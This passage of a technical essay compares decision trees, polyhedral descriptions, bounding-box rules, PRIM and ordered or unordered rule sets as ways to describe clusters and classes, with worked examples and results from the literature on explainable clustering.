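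No method is likely to be fast on every dataset, because the problem is NP-hard even for a single cluster with no errors allowed. Lawless and Günlük prove this with 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of statements such as "A or not B or C". Each of the n variables gets two features, one for "true" and one for "false". The cluster has one member, whose features are all 0, and each available condition requires one feature to be 0. Each variable also gets an outsider with a 1 in both of that variable's features. Excluding these n outsiders with only n conditions requires choosing exactly one condition per variable, which sets the variable to true or false. Each statement gets an outsider too, with a 1 in the three features that would make the statement true. The chosen conditions exclude this outsider only if those settings make the statement true.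 So a description with n conditions exists exactly when all the statements can be true together.

### Ten datasets

Lawless and Günlük ran k-means on ten public datasets, most of them from the UCI repository, and used a standard measure of cluster quality to choose the number of clusters for each, from 2 to 10. They compared the polyhedra with trees from CART and from IMM, an algorithm designed for k-means clusters. Both kinds of tree had one leaf per cluster. The last column gives the lowest score possible for such a tree, calculated from the minimum total depth at two points per test.

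| Dataset | Clusters | Accuracy: IMM | Accuracy: CART | Accuracy: polyhedra | Score: IMM | Score: CART | Score: one-feature polyhedra | Score: three-feature polyhedra | Lowest possible tree score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 3 | 99.93% | 99.63% | 99.95% | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Bank | 7 | 97.74% | 92.79% | 97.74% | 44 | 42 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Default | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
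| Seeds | 2 | 98.57% | 98.57% | 99.05%, 100% | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Zoo | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 18 | 18 | 14 | 14 | 16 |
| Iris | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Framingham | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 48 | 48 | 48 | 44 | 48 |
| Wine | 2 | 97.19% | 97.19% | 98.88% | 4 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Libras | 10 | 82.50% | 78.06% | 98.06% | 98 | 82 | 84 | 80 | 68 |
| Spam | 2 | 99.98% | 99.98% | 99.98% | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

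(The two versions of the polyhedra differ in accuracy only on seeds.)

The polyhedra were at least as accurate as the trees on every dataset. They scored lower than both trees on zoo and bank, and the three-feature version also scored lower on framingham and libras. But a saving was possible on only five of the ten datasets, because the others have just two clusters.

The clearest result is on the zoo dataset. Both versions of the polyhedra described its four clusters without errors using seven one-feature conditions, for a score of 14. No tree with four leaves could have matched this. Apart from the number of legs, the zoo features are yes-or-no, and four descriptions that never overlap need at least eight conditions on such features. Unless the seven-condition descriptions rely on the number of legs, they must therefore overlap in a part of the feature space that contains no data points.

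On the bank dataset, the polyhedra were as accurate as the IMM tree and scored 40 instead of 44. CART scored 42 but made about three times as many errors. A well-balanced tree with seven leaves could also score 40, but the result doesn't show whether a tree with that score could be as accurate on these clusters.

For Framingham, a dataset from a heart study, member-only descriptions are no shorter than the tree paths. The trees used three features in total, and every path has exactly three tests, which suggests that the eight clusters are the eight combinations of three yes-or-no features. If so, each cluster has three neighbours that differ from it in just one feature, and excluding each neighbour takes a separate condition on that feature. No combination would be empty, so dropping any condition would let in members of another cluster.

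The lower score of 44 came from conditions that combine features. For example, only the combination x = 1, y = 0, z = 1 satisfies x − y + z ≥ 2. This half-space scores 4, while the three separate conditions on x, y and z score 6. If the clusters are what the figures suggest, using one such half-space for each of the eight clusters would lower the total to 32, and using one for only two of them would give the reported 44.

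So the search probably missed a much simpler solution for framingham. In each version, eight of the ten complexity searches, including the one for framingham, hit the five-minute limit. On adult, the reported score of 10 can't be the minimum either. A separate run that minimised the number of features needed only one, and three clusters on a single feature never need more than four one-feature conditions, which score 8. Lawless and Günlük say that on small datasets, which don't include adult or framingham, a shorter run would often have found equally good solutions, because many solutions tie and the remaining time goes into proving that none is better.

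### More accuracy for more conditions

On wine, the trees scored 4 with five errors, and the one-feature polyhedra scored 10 with two. The polyhedra needed three extra conditions to explain three more wines. The search for short descriptions could not accept more errors in exchange for fewer conditions, because it allows only 5 percent more errors than the lowest number, and 5 percent of 2 is less than one whole error.

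On the libras dataset, the polyhedra left 7 of 360 points unexplained, while IMM left 63 and CART left 79. The polyhedra were far more accurate than CART at about the same score, but they used 18 features, while the trees used 9. A tree with more leaves could also have been more accurate, because with ten leaves for ten clusters, each tree had to describe every cluster with a single box that couldn't overlap the others.

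Lawless and Günlük also varied the error budget on the three datasets where the polyhedra were more accurate but less simple than the trees. They report that, at the same accuracy, the polyhedra were as simple as the trees on all three, measured by the number of features for libras and seeds and by the complexity score for wine. The match on wine is expected in theory, because the tree's paths are themselves a valid set of polyhedra.

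The experiment also compared two ways of searching. CART chooses one test at a time and never revises it, and it built each tree in less than half a second. The program that found the polyhedra considers whole descriptions and may need minutes. Part of the difference in scores may therefore be due to the search. The lowest possible tree score sets a limit on how much of that difference a better tree algorithm could remove. On zoo, the limit is two of the four points.

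In other ways, the setup favoured trees. Each cluster had only one leaf, which ruled out the case with the largest known savings, where a cluster is scattered over many leaves. K-means also produces convex clusters, which suit a single polyhedron or a single leaf, so the results are weak evidence about clusters with irregular shapes.

A description can ignore the rest of the space and still be inaccurate. A third method in the comparison describes each cluster with a typical member and a ball around it, and doesn't have to cover anything else. It explained only 66.4 percent of the adult dataset, while both trees explained more than 99 percent, because a ball fits a cluster poorly unless the cluster is about equally wide in all directions.

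### The bird cluster

Lawless and Günlük draw their conclusion about full partitions from comparing three descriptions of one of the four zoo clusters, which consists mainly of birds. The tree describes the cluster as having no tail, being a predator and not being domestic. The polyhedral description is "airborne". The third method picks a ladybird as the typical member, which doesn't make it obvious that the cluster is mainly birds.

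The public data don't fit this account. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Zoo* (1990) lists 101 animals, 20 of them birds, and Crowe (2022), in *Zoo Animal Classification*, prints the values for all 20. All of them have tails, so no bird matches the tree's description. Nine of the birds are predators and three are domestic, and no combination of answers to the three tests fits more than nine of the 20.

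"Airborne" fits 16 of the birds, all except the kiwi, the ostrich, the penguin and the rhea. It also fits the wasp. The cluster could still be mainly birds, since k-means groups animals without using their zoological class. But Lawless and Günlük report 100 percent accuracy for both methods on this dataset, so the two descriptions should pick out the same animals. They don't, because none of the 16 airborne birds matches the tree's path. The published picture of the tree may have the wrong feature names, or it may show a different cluster.

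Even if the picture were right, it would be weak evidence about partitions. If "airborne" separates the cluster perfectly from all the others, a tree can test it first, and the cluster's path then also has only one condition. The three-condition path would result from the order in which the algorithm chose its tests. With "airborne" at the root, though, the four paths still have at least nine tests in total, while the polyhedra needed seven conditions. The total scores support the conclusion much better than the bird example does.

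### Several rectangles for one cluster

A single polyhedron can't match the shape of a cluster that forms a ring or an L. Lawless and Günlük leave descriptions with several polyhedra to future work, but Gao and Ester had already described clusters with several rectangles joined by "or". Each rectangle is the bounding box of some of the members, the smallest box that contains them.

A tight bounding box limits every feature from above and below, which makes its description longer than a tree's path even though the box covers much less of the space. One example describes "nerds" by ranges for grades, eyesight and minutes in the gym. This counts as one rectangle but contains six conditions, two for each range. The bounding box of the supermarket's daily customers is "12 to 20 visits and $10 to $20 per visit", which is four conditions. The tree needs two, and the shortest member-only description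 needs one.

A cluster's bounding box already excludes every point beyond it, so a description only has to exclude the outsiders inside the box. Gao and Ester use this in a second format, which describes a cluster as its bounding box minus rectangles of outsiders. For a cluster that surrounds a hole, the first format needs four rectangles, one for each side of the hole, while the second needs only two, the bounding box and the hole. A third format combines the first two, so each part of a cluster can be described in whichever way suits it.

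A tree has to build the same frame from leaves that don't overlap. Suppose the hole is the area where x and y are both between 1 and 2. Four one-condition rules describe the frame: x under 1, x over 2, y under 1, or y over 2. A tree that tests these conditions in turn is a chain, as for "at least one of m features", so its four paths to the frame have 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 conditions in total. The path to the hole has four conditions, so this tree describes the hole efficiently but uses more conditions for the frame than the rules do.

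Gao and Ester measure accuracy with two shares:

recall = members covered / all members

precision = members covered / all points covered

A description with 100 percent precision and recall may need many rectangles, so the goal is to find the most accurate description of a given length. Users can also fix either precision or recall. Fixing precision at 100 percent excludes every outsider but may miss members, while fixing recall at 100 percent includes every member but may let in outsiders. Lawless and Günlük's error budget doesn't distinguish between these mistakes, because a missed member and an included outsider each count as one error.

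These problems are NP-hard too, so Gao and Ester use approximate methods. Their program sorts the points along one feature and goes through them in order, growing rectangles for the cluster and for the outsiders at the same time. It adds each point to the rectangle that has to stretch least, and closes a rectangle when it can't grow without taking in a point of the other kind. The resulting set of rectangles has no errors. A second program then shortens the description one step at a time, choosing whichever of two changes reduces accuracy less. It can merge two rectangles into their common bounding box, which may let outsiders in, or delete a rectangle, which may leave members out. The user can stop at any length.

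### Peeling a box with PRIM

Sometimes only one group needs a description. For example, analysts who plan for floods or energy shortages run a simulation thousands of times with different assumptions to find out which ones make a policy fail. This is called scenario discovery, and the most common method for it is PRIM, the Patient Rule Induction Method (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026, *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery*).

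PRIM starts with a box that contains all the data. It then peels off a thin slice at one end of one input, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of interesting cases in the box, and repeats this many times. Afterwards it tries to paste thin slices back on, in case an earlier peel went too far. Analysts judge the box by three criteria:

- Coverage is the share of all interesting cases that lie in the box.
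- Density is the share of cases in the box that are interesting.
- Interpretability is usually measured by the number of inputs that the description restricts and the number of boxes.

Coverage and density are other names for recall and precision. Suppose that 1,000 runs are spread evenly over two inputs, demand and fuel price, each scaled from 0 to 1. The policy fails in the 200 runs where demand is over 0.6 and the fuel price is over 0.5. Before any peeling, coverage is 100 percent and density is 20 percent. If each peel removes 5 percent of the remaining runs, PRIM can make 30 peels without removing a failure. The box then contains about 215 runs, with 100 percent coverage and 93 percent density. After two more peels it contains about 194 runs, all of them failures, and coverage has dropped to 97 percent. The analyst can choose between these boxes.

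The description stays short no matter how many peels are made, because a later peel at the same end of an input's range replaces the earlier limit. After 32 peels, the description still has only two conditions, one on demand and one on fuel price.

A tree can describe the failures just as well here by testing demand and then fuel price, which gives them a path with the same two conditions. In general, if one box with c conditions contains the whole group, a tree can test those conditions in turn and send every "no" to a leaf for uninteresting cases. The path to the group then has c tests, so covering the rest of the space adds leaves to the tree but nothing to the group's description. The analyst can ignore those extra leaves.

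This changes when the group needs two boxes that overlap. If a policy fails when demand and fuel price are both high, or when rainfall and storage are both low, two boxes describe the failures with four conditions in total. A tree has to repeat one pair of conditions on two branches, as it did for the supermarket's regular customers, so its paths to failure have nine conditions in total.

### PRIM and CART in scenario discovery

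Lempert, Bryant and Bankes compared PRIM with CART in 2008 on four artificial shapes, made of barrels that taper or intersect, in 3 and 10 dimensions. According to ter Horst and colleagues, Lempert's team found that CART has the advantage of running automatically, but typically makes many splits, which are hard to interpret. It can also miss the overall pattern because it picks the cut that looks best at each step.

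In a group like the intersecting barrels, a tree has to cut one part to describe another. But the barrels are also round, and neither method can match a curved edge exactly with one-feature conditions. PRIM stops at a box and loses some coverage or density, while CART can keep splitting to get closer to the edge. Some of CART's extra splits may therefore improve accuracy, so a fair comparison of length would use descriptions with equal coverage and density.

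A square standing on one of its corners shows how much a single box can lose. In this example, the interesting cases fill the area where |x| + |y| ≤ 1, and a box with sides parallel to the axes surrounds the centre.

| Box | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|
| x and y between −0.5 and 0.5 | 50% | 100% |
| x and y between −0.7 and 0.7 | 82% | 84% |
| x and y between −1 and 1 | 100% | 50% |

Each box has four conditions and a complexity score of 8. Four half-spaces that combine x and y, such as x + y ≤ 1, describe the square perfectly with a score of 12. A tree with one-feature tests can only approximate the slanted sides with a staircase of leaves. A variant called PCA-PRIM rotates the data before peeling, so one box can fit a tilted shape. But each side of the box then involves a mixture of the original inputs, which makes the description harder to interpret. The method also has trouble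 with categorical inputs.

Ter Horst and colleagues found four earlier comparisons of scenario discovery methods. Each used its own test cases and measures, often designed with a particular method in mind. The test for PCA-PRIM, for instance, used ten artificial datasets that were deliberately tilted. Such results are hard to combine into a general conclusion about PRIM and trees.

To make comparisons easier, ter Horst and colleagues propose a common set of test shapes, which includes tilted and curved regions, blurred edges and irrelevant inputs. They used it to compare HHCART(D), a tree algorithm whose cuts can combine several inputs, with the established methods PRIM and CART, and HHCART(D) did no better. HHCART(D) still has to divide the whole space, so this result concerns the kind of cut rather than the requirement to cover everything. Polyhedral descriptions allow combined cuts without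 that requirement, so running them on the same shapes could separate the two effects.

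## Ways to shorten what a tree says

An analyst can often shorten a tree's descriptions without replacing the tree. The safest way is to delete from a path only the conditions that can't affect a prediction anywhere in the feature space.

### Dropping conditions from one path

*On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* gives a procedure for this:

1. Choose a feature on the path and lift its condition.
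2. Go through the tree from the root. At a test of a feature that still has a condition, follow only the branches that agree with it. At any other test, follow every branch.
3. If this leads to a leaf with a different prediction, restore the condition. Otherwise, delete it.
4. Do the same for each of the other features on the path.

For example, this tree has four yes-or-no features and predicts 1 or 0:

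```
p?
├─ no:  r?
│       ├─ no:  0
│       └─ yes: 1
└─ yes: q?
        ├─ no:  r?
        │       ├─ no:  0
        │       └─ yes: 1
        └─ yes: r?
                ├─ no:  1
                └─ yes: s?
                        ├─ no:  0
                        └─ yes: 1
```

On the longest path to the prediction 1, all four answers are "yes". If we try the features in the order p, q, r, s, the procedure runs as follows:

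| Condition lifted | Conditions still in force | Reachable leaf with prediction 0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | q, r, s | none | delete p |
| q | r, s | none | delete q |
| r | s | p no, r no | restore r |
| s | r | p, q, r yes, s no | restore s |

The path explanation is "r and s", but the order in which we try to delete conditions matters. If we try r first, we can delete it, because the tree still predicts 1 for every point with p, q and s. We then can't delete any of these three conditions, so the procedure ends with a longer explanation.

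The three leaves that predict 0 show why. To exclude the leaf "p no, r no", an explanation must contain p or r. To exclude "p yes, q no, r no", it must contain q or r. To exclude the last leaf, it must contain s. Keeping r excludes the first two leaves, but the procedure may delete r because it doesn't consider later steps.

Finding one explanation that can't be shortened is easy, because the procedure goes through the tree at most once for each feature on the path. Finding the smallest explanation means choosing the fewest conditions that include at least one from each leaf's list. This is the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard, and finding a smallest explanation for a decision tree is NP-hard too. This hardly matters on short paths, where a computer can try every subset of the features (six features have only 64). For longer paths, the paper uses solvers for logical formulas. The smallest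 explanation can be noticeably shorter than the average one. The 10-test path with 39 explanations has one with two features, but the average is 3.8.

Removing the redundancy from IAI trees took 0.06 seconds, compared with an average training time of 70 seconds. For ITI trees it took 0.29 seconds, which was longer than the average training time of 0.1 seconds. The slowest dataset for ITI was Letter, where one explanation took about 0.05 seconds.

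### Conditions that matter only where there are no data

This procedure can't shorten the tree for the ten animals because the tree has no redundant tests. The owls' path, for example, keeps "doesn't bark" only to rule out animals that both bark and hoot, and the data contain none.

One remedy is to declare such combinations impossible. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* also translates the search into a set of logical clauses, and one can add constraints on the feature space to that set. The search stays fast if the constraints are Horn clauses, a simple type that includes "no animal both barks and meows". With one such constraint for each of the 45 pairs of noises, every path except the ducks' shrinks to one condition, such as "hoots" for the owls. The ducks' path keeps all nine conditions because each excludes a known animal. Overall, the constraints reduce the total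 number of conditions from 54 to 18.

Another remedy is to use the training data to decide which conditions to delete. Quinlan, who developed ID3, described such a method in *Generating Production Rules from Decision Trees* (1987). It turns each path into a rule and deletes a condition if a statistical test on the training cases doesn't show that it matters. It then removes rules that don't help to classify the cases, and assigns any case that fits no rule to a default class. If the data contain enough animals of each kind, deleting conditions this way also reduces the total to 18.

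Neither remedy reduces the total to the 10 conditions of the member-only descriptions. Deleting a condition can only widen a region, so the ten descriptions still cover the whole feature space, which takes at least 18 conditions. Reaching 10 requires replacing the ducks' nine conditions with "quacks", which the tree never tests.

### Rewriting the whole tree as rules

Shortening each path separately can produce the same rule more than once. In the tree for the supermarket's regular customers, two paths shrink to "c and d". McTavish and colleagues simplify the whole tree at once. For a tree with two classes, their method has four steps:

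1. Turn every test into a yes-or-no feature.
2. Join the paths to each class with "or", which gives one formula per class.
3. List all the prime implicants of each formula.
4. For each class, choose the smallest collection of prime implicants that covers all its cases.

The last two steps are the Quine–McCluskey method, which dates from the 1950s. The regulars' tree has seven paths with 21 conditions, 9 for the regulars and 12 for everyone else. The method reduces them to six rules with 12 conditions:

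- regular: "a and b", or "c and d"
- other: "no a and no c", or "no a and no d", or "no b and no c", or "no b and no d"

These rules make the same predictions as the tree, but they no longer form a partition. A customer with all four features fits both rules for regulars, and a customer with none fits all four rules for the others. Of the 16 possible combinations, six fit more than one rule. The two rules for regulars cover four combinations each but only seven together, so their sizes don't add up the way leaf sizes do.

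The smallest rule set can also omit valid reasons for a prediction. For example, if a function's answer is x₂ when x₁ is 1 and x₃ when x₁ is 0, two rules cover every case where the answer is 1: "x₁ and x₂" and "x₃ and not x₁". But "x₂ and x₃" also guarantees the answer 1, and it is the only one of the three rules that can be used when x₁ is unknown. McTavish and colleagues therefore also use the full list of prime implicants, called the Blake canonical form.

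### Trees that make the same predictions

The rewriting also shows when two trees differ only in the order of their tests. For example, a tree for "x₁ and x₂" can test either feature first. McTavish and colleagues call trees predictively equivalent if they make the same prediction at every point. They prove that their method gives two trees the same rule set exactly when the trees are predictively equivalent.

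The paper measures how common this is with a program that lists all trees up to depth 3 whose score is close to the best possible. The score combines errors with a penalty for each leaf. The table shows averages over five splits of each dataset. A final split is pointless if both sides lead to the same prediction.

| Dataset | Near-optimal trees | Without pointless final splits | Predictively different |
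|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 12,785 | 3,913 | 2,135 |
| Coupon | 666 | 136 | 55 |
| Wine Quality | 6,936 | 2,341 | 1,409 |
| Wisconsin (breast cancer) | 24,052 | 11,990 | 4,657 |

Even without the pointless splits, there were 1.7 to 2.6 times as many trees as distinct sets of predictions. The conditions on a path can therefore depend on which of several trees with the same predictions a program happens to return.

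Another experiment removed each yes-or-no feature value with 50 percent probability. Depth-3 CART trees could still classify 2.4 to 3.9 times as many cases using the logical form as they could by following a path. A third experiment gave each feature a random price and trained a program to choose which feature to buy next, stopping as soon as the known values guaranteed a prediction. This lowered the average cost on all four datasets. Stopping early also addresses part of Cendrowska's complaint about unnecessary tests, since an optician could stop once the answer was certain. None of these experiments measured how many conditions the rewriting saves.

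### When the list of conditions explodes

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev prove that the rewriting can take exponential time and memory even for a small tree. Their example is a tree that tests features in pairs. If neither feature of a pair is present, the tree predicts 0, and if exactly one is present, it predicts 1. If both are present, the tree goes on to the next pair. After the last pair, one extra feature determines the prediction.

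With r pairs, this tree has only 6r + 3 nodes, but the prediction 1 has 3 × 2^r − 2 prime implicants. The number roughly doubles with each pair, because every prime implicant for the later pairs can be combined with either feature of the new one. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev timed the same software library that McTavish and colleagues had used:

| Pairs | Nodes in the tree | Prime implicants for 1 | Time |
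|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21 | 22 | 0.13 seconds |
| 4 | 27 | 46 | 0.57 seconds |
| 5 | 33 | 94 | 40 seconds |
| 6 | 39 | 190 | 46 minutes |
| 7 | 45 | 382 | unfinished after 42 hours |

Only the intermediate list grows this long, not the final rule set. The tree's paths to the prediction 1 are already a valid rule set, so 15 rules are enough for seven pairs.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev designed this tree to be difficult, but simplification can also take too long on ordinary data. McTavish and colleagues tried trees of up to depth 5, but their runs on COMPAS and Wine Quality did not finish within 12 hours, so the team stopped simplifying formulas with more than eight variables. They also give a much faster algorithm for cases with missing values, which follows every branch a case might take and checks whether all the leaves it reaches give the same prediction.

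A second objection, about correctness, is that two equivalent trees could end up with different rule sets, because a function can have several smallest ones. For example, "a, b and c are not all equal" can be written as "a without b, or b without c, or c without a" or as "b without a, or c without b, or a without c". McTavish and colleagues prevent this by sorting the prime implicants and requiring the program to break ties the same way every time. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev reply that many programming languages don't guarantee such consistency. This is a fair point about the proof, but their example is only a function with two smallest rule sets, and it doesn't show the software failing.

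Their own test for equivalence needs no rule set. It compares each path in one tree with each path in the other that leads to a different prediction. The trees disagree at any point that satisfies both paths. If there is no such point for any pair, the trees are equivalent, because every point lies on exactly one path in each tree. The partition into leaves, which makes descriptions long, therefore also makes this test simple. For two trees with about 6,000 nodes each, the test took under eight minutes, and finding one path explanation took under four.

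These faster methods don't find the smallest rule set for the whole tree, and Marques-Silva and Ignatiev acknowledge that a small set can help interpretability. A compromise is to shorten each path separately, then delete duplicate rules. For the regulars' tree, this gives the same six rules as the full method. In other cases it may leave a rule that the others already cover, but it always finishes quickly.

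### Training trees for short explanations

One can also train a tree to have short paths instead of shortening a finished tree. Souza and colleagues do this by limiting explanation size, the number of different features on a path. They consider both its largest value and its average over the data points, which is 1.75 for the first supermarket tree and 1 for the visits-only tree. An algorithm that considered only explanation size could produce long paths by testing the same feature repeatedly, so theirs also limits depth. It keeps the average and worst-case values of both measures within a factor of order log n of the best possible. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a factor of smaller order unless P = NP.

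This objective helps only when several tests of one feature can merge into a range, as in the Sensorless example. Tests of yes-or-no features never merge, so the tree for the ten animals would still have 54 conditions.

### One leaf per cluster

When the groups are clusters, another option is to let them change slightly to fit a small tree. Dasgupta and colleagues do this with trees that have one leaf per cluster. They use the clustering cost to measure how much worse the clustering becomes. For k-means, this cost is the sum of the squared distances from each point to the centre of its cluster. For k-medians, it is the sum of the unsquared distances, measured along the coordinate axes.

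Their algorithm, IMM (Iterative Mistake Minimization), starts with the centres and clusters from an ordinary clustering. At each node, it tries every threshold on every feature that leaves at least one centre on each side. A point counts as a mistake if the threshold separates it from its centre. IMM chooses the threshold with the fewest mistakes, sets those points aside for the rest of the construction, and repeats this on each side until every leaf has one centre.

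An example in the paper shows how this differs from an ordinary tree learner. Two clusters have 500 points each, packed closely around (−2, 0) and (2, 0). A third has only two points, (−2, v) and (2, v), where v is large. ID3 starts with a vertical cut between the two large clusters because this lowers the entropy by almost 1 bit, whereas a horizontal cut below the two distant points lowers it by only 0.02 bits. But the vertical cut also separates the two distant points, so in a tree with three leaves, at least one of those points has to share a leaf with a large cluster. IMM starts with the horizontal cut because it counts no mistakes for that cut and one for the vertical cut.

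With v = 100, ID3's clustering has a cost of nearly 10,000, while IMM's has a cost of about 8 plus the small spread within the large clusters. The trees each have three leaves and five conditions in total, and differ only in how well they fit the data.

One leaf per cluster doesn't guarantee short paths either. Dasgupta and colleagues give an example with k points that, like the ten animals, only a chain of depth k − 1 can separate. According to *Explaining Kernel Clustering via Decision Trees* (2024), later work proved that reducing the depth is impossible for explainable k-means and k-medians in general.

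### The price in fit

The price of explainability is the worst-case ratio of the cost of the best clustering from a tree with k leaves to the cost of the best clustering of any kind. For k-medians, it grows in proportion to log k. *Almost Tight Approximation Algorithms for Explainable Clustering* (2021) uses the depth of each centre's leaf to prove that it can't grow more slowly. A simplified version of the argument shows how path length turns into clustering cost.

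Suppose there are m yes-or-no features and k centres, and any two centres differ in at least a quarter of the features. For each feature, every cluster has one member that differs from the centre in only that feature. Each cluster also has many members exactly at its centre, enough that putting two centres in one leaf would greatly increase the clustering error.

In the ordinary clustering, each cluster has m members at distance 1 from its centre, so the distances add up to m. In the tree, every test on the path to a centre separates it from the member that differs in that feature. That member is assigned to another centre, at a distance of at least m/4 − 1. A centre at depth h loses h members, whose distances add up to about h × m/4 or more. The average depth of k leaves is at least log₂ k, so the total distance rises by a factor of order log k.

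The table shows how the bounds on the price have changed since Dasgupta and colleagues introduced the problem. H is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(k − 1), which is close to ln k.

| Year | k-medians: at least | k-medians: at most | k-means: at least | k-means: at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | order log k | order k | order log k | order k² |
| 2023 | about ln k | 1 + H | order k | order k ln ln k |

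The 2023 upper bounds come from *The Price of Explainability for Clustering*, which also proves the lower bound for k-medians. For k-medians with ten clusters, there is always a tree whose total distance from points to their centers is at most 3.83 times that of the best clustering. K-means squares the distances, so mistakes add far more to the total, and the ratio between the best tree's total and the best clustering's can grow at least in proportion to the number of clusters.

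These are worst cases, and IMM's trees fitted all of Lawless and Günlük's datasets closely except libras.

The algorithm that achieves 1 + H for k-medians chooses its thresholds at random. *Early Discoveries of Algorithmist I* (Kulkarni, 2026) reports an AI research agent's proof that a method without randomness can achieve the same bound if either the number of clusters or the number of features is fixed. The method uses dynamic programming, which builds the solution from solutions to smaller problems.

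IMM also needs clusters with centres, which many clustering methods don't produce. *SpEx* (Argov and Wagner, 2025) removes this restriction. Its algorithm links every pair of points in the same cluster and looks for thresholds that break few links relative to the number of links on each side. In the example with the two distant points, the horizontal cut breaks no links and the vertical cut breaks one, so the algorithm also starts with the horizontal cut. It can follow clusters shaped like two interlocking crescents, which k-means fails to find.

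Adding leaves can avoid the loss of fit, but it makes the descriptions longer again. *ExKMC* starts with IMM's tree and keeps making the leaf split that lowers the cost most, without changing the k original centres. With enough leaves, a tree can match any clustering exactly. But doubling the leaves from three to six raises the minimum total path length from 5 tests to 16. Argov and Wagner also mention trees whose cuts combine several features. These can reproduce any k-means clustering without extra cost, but each condition is harder to read.

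## What a description loses when it is not a partition

Siala and colleagues treat a tree as a rule set with one rule per path. Every possible input fits exactly one rule, so a tree never needs a default answer or a way to settle conflicts. The groups also share one set of questions, so a person can place a new case by following a single path. With member-only descriptions, the person has to check every description to be sure that only one fits. For the ten animals, this means checking all ten noises, while the tree needs 5.4 tests on average if the animals are equally common.

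### Gaps and conflicts in a small rule set

Ignatiev, Lam and colleagues (2021), in *A Scalable Two Stage Approach to Computing Optimal Decision Sets*, use four past invitations to predict whether a friend will agree to a date:

| Day | Venue | Weather | TV that evening | Date? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekday | Dinner | Warm | Bad | yes/no: no |
| Weekend | Club | Warm | Bad | yes/no: yes |
| Weekend | Club | Warm | Bad | yes/no: yes |
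| Weekend | Club | Cold | Good | yes/no: no |

One of their rule sets fits all four cases:

- good TV: no
- weekday: no
- warm weekend: yes

A warm weekend with good TV fits a rule for each answer, and a cold weekend with bad TV fits no rule.

Replacing "warm weekend" with "weekend with bad TV" removes both the gap and the conflict. The rules "good TV" and "weekday" still overlap, but this does no harm because both give the answer "no". Each version has four conditions, the fewest that can fit these data, so allowing the gap and the conflict did not make the rules any shorter. For the ten animals, however, removing the overlaps took 44 extra conditions.

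### Default rules, rule order and voting

Rule learners usually repair gaps and conflicts instead of preventing them. *The CN2 Induction Algorithm* (Clark and Niblett, 1989) describes a program that, like GREEDY3, finds one rule at a time and sets aside the examples that rule covers. The program keeps the rules in the order it found them and ends the list with a default rule, which predicts the most common class in the training data.

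To classify a new case, CN2 goes down the list and uses the first rule that fits, so the order settles conflicts. If no other rule fits, it uses the default rule. For comparison, Clark and Niblett also built AQR, which produces unordered rules. When the matching rules conflict, AQR predicts the most common class among the training examples they cover. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) instead uses the matching rule with the best combination of precision and recall on the training data.

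These repairs, and two small trees that fit the same four cases, give different answers about the friend:

| Method | Warm weekend, good TV | Cold weekend, bad TV |
|---|---|---|
| "Good TV" comes before "warm weekend" | no | default |
| "Warm weekend" comes before "good TV" | yes | default |
| Vote between the two matching rules | yes | default |
| Best-scoring rule | yes | default |
| Tree that tests day, then TV | no | yes |
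| Tree that tests day, then weather | yes | no |

The vote is two to one, because "warm weekend" covers two past cases and "good TV" covers one. The default doesn't help with the cold weekend, since "yes" and "no" are equally common in the data.

In Lakkaraju and colleagues' experiments, the program had to use the default or the tie-breaking rule in 14 to 22 percent of cases. They point out that the choice of default can also reflect how serious different mistakes are. In fraud detection, for example, the default could be fraud, the rare class, so that fewer frauds go unnoticed.

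Siala and colleagues checked whether two rules with different predictions could apply to the same point. This was possible for about 50 percent of the pairs from Orange, a data-mining library, and 99 percent of those from Boomer, which combines many overlapping rules to improve accuracy. The check covers all possible points, so these percentages don't measure how often a user would meet a conflict.

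Conflicts also weaken explanations. According to Ignatiev and colleagues, unordered rules have the advantage that any matching rule for the predicted class explains the prediction. Siala and colleagues prove that a rule guarantees its prediction if it doesn't conflict with any other. "Warm weekend" conflicts with "good TV", so a user can't be sure it leads to a "yes" without also knowing how the program settles conflicts.

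### Negations hidden in ordered rules

An ordered list with a default rule is a partition again, because each point belongs to the first rule it fits or, if there is none, to the default. The extra conditions come back too, but they don't appear on the page. Lakkaraju and colleagues give this example of a list for diagnosing patients, in which BMI (body mass index) and doctor visits are on a rescaled range:

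- respiratory illness, smoker, aged 50 or over: lung cancer
- otherwise, at risk of depression: depression
- otherwise, BMI at least 0.2, aged 60 or over: diabetes
- otherwise, headaches, dizziness: depression
- otherwise, doctor visits at least 0.3: diabetes
- otherwise, tiredness: depression
- otherwise: diabetes

The rule about BMI has two conditions of its own, but it applies only to patients who fit neither of the rules above it. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore include the conditions of all earlier rules in a rule's length, which gives this one a length of six. By this count, the list has 3 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 9 + 10 = 40 conditions before the final default, although only ten are written out.

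A tree would need even more conditions for the BMI rule, because a path can't contain a condition such as "not both a smoker and ill". Patients over 60 fall outside the lung cancer rule if they have no respiratory illness, or if they have one but don't smoke. The BMI rule therefore becomes two paths that don't overlap, one with four conditions and one with five.

This way of counting strongly affects comparisons. On the medical data, the unordered set that Lakkaraju and colleagues learned has 12 rules with an average length of 3.17. A competing method, Bayesian Decision Lists, produced 11 ordered rules averaging 8.46. If those 11 rules are about equally long as printed, each has only about 1.4 printed conditions, so the list probably looks shorter than the set. Someone who reads the list from the top has already ruled out the earlier rules and needs only the printed conditions. The longer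 count is right for someone who wants to know what the list implies about one disease.

Unordered rules also leave parts of their descriptions unwritten. A rule that can lose a tie to another rule has an exception that its text doesn't mention, and the default group is described only as "everyone else". Describing that group explicitly can take exponentially many rules, as it did for the customers who lacked at least one feature from each of the ten pairs.

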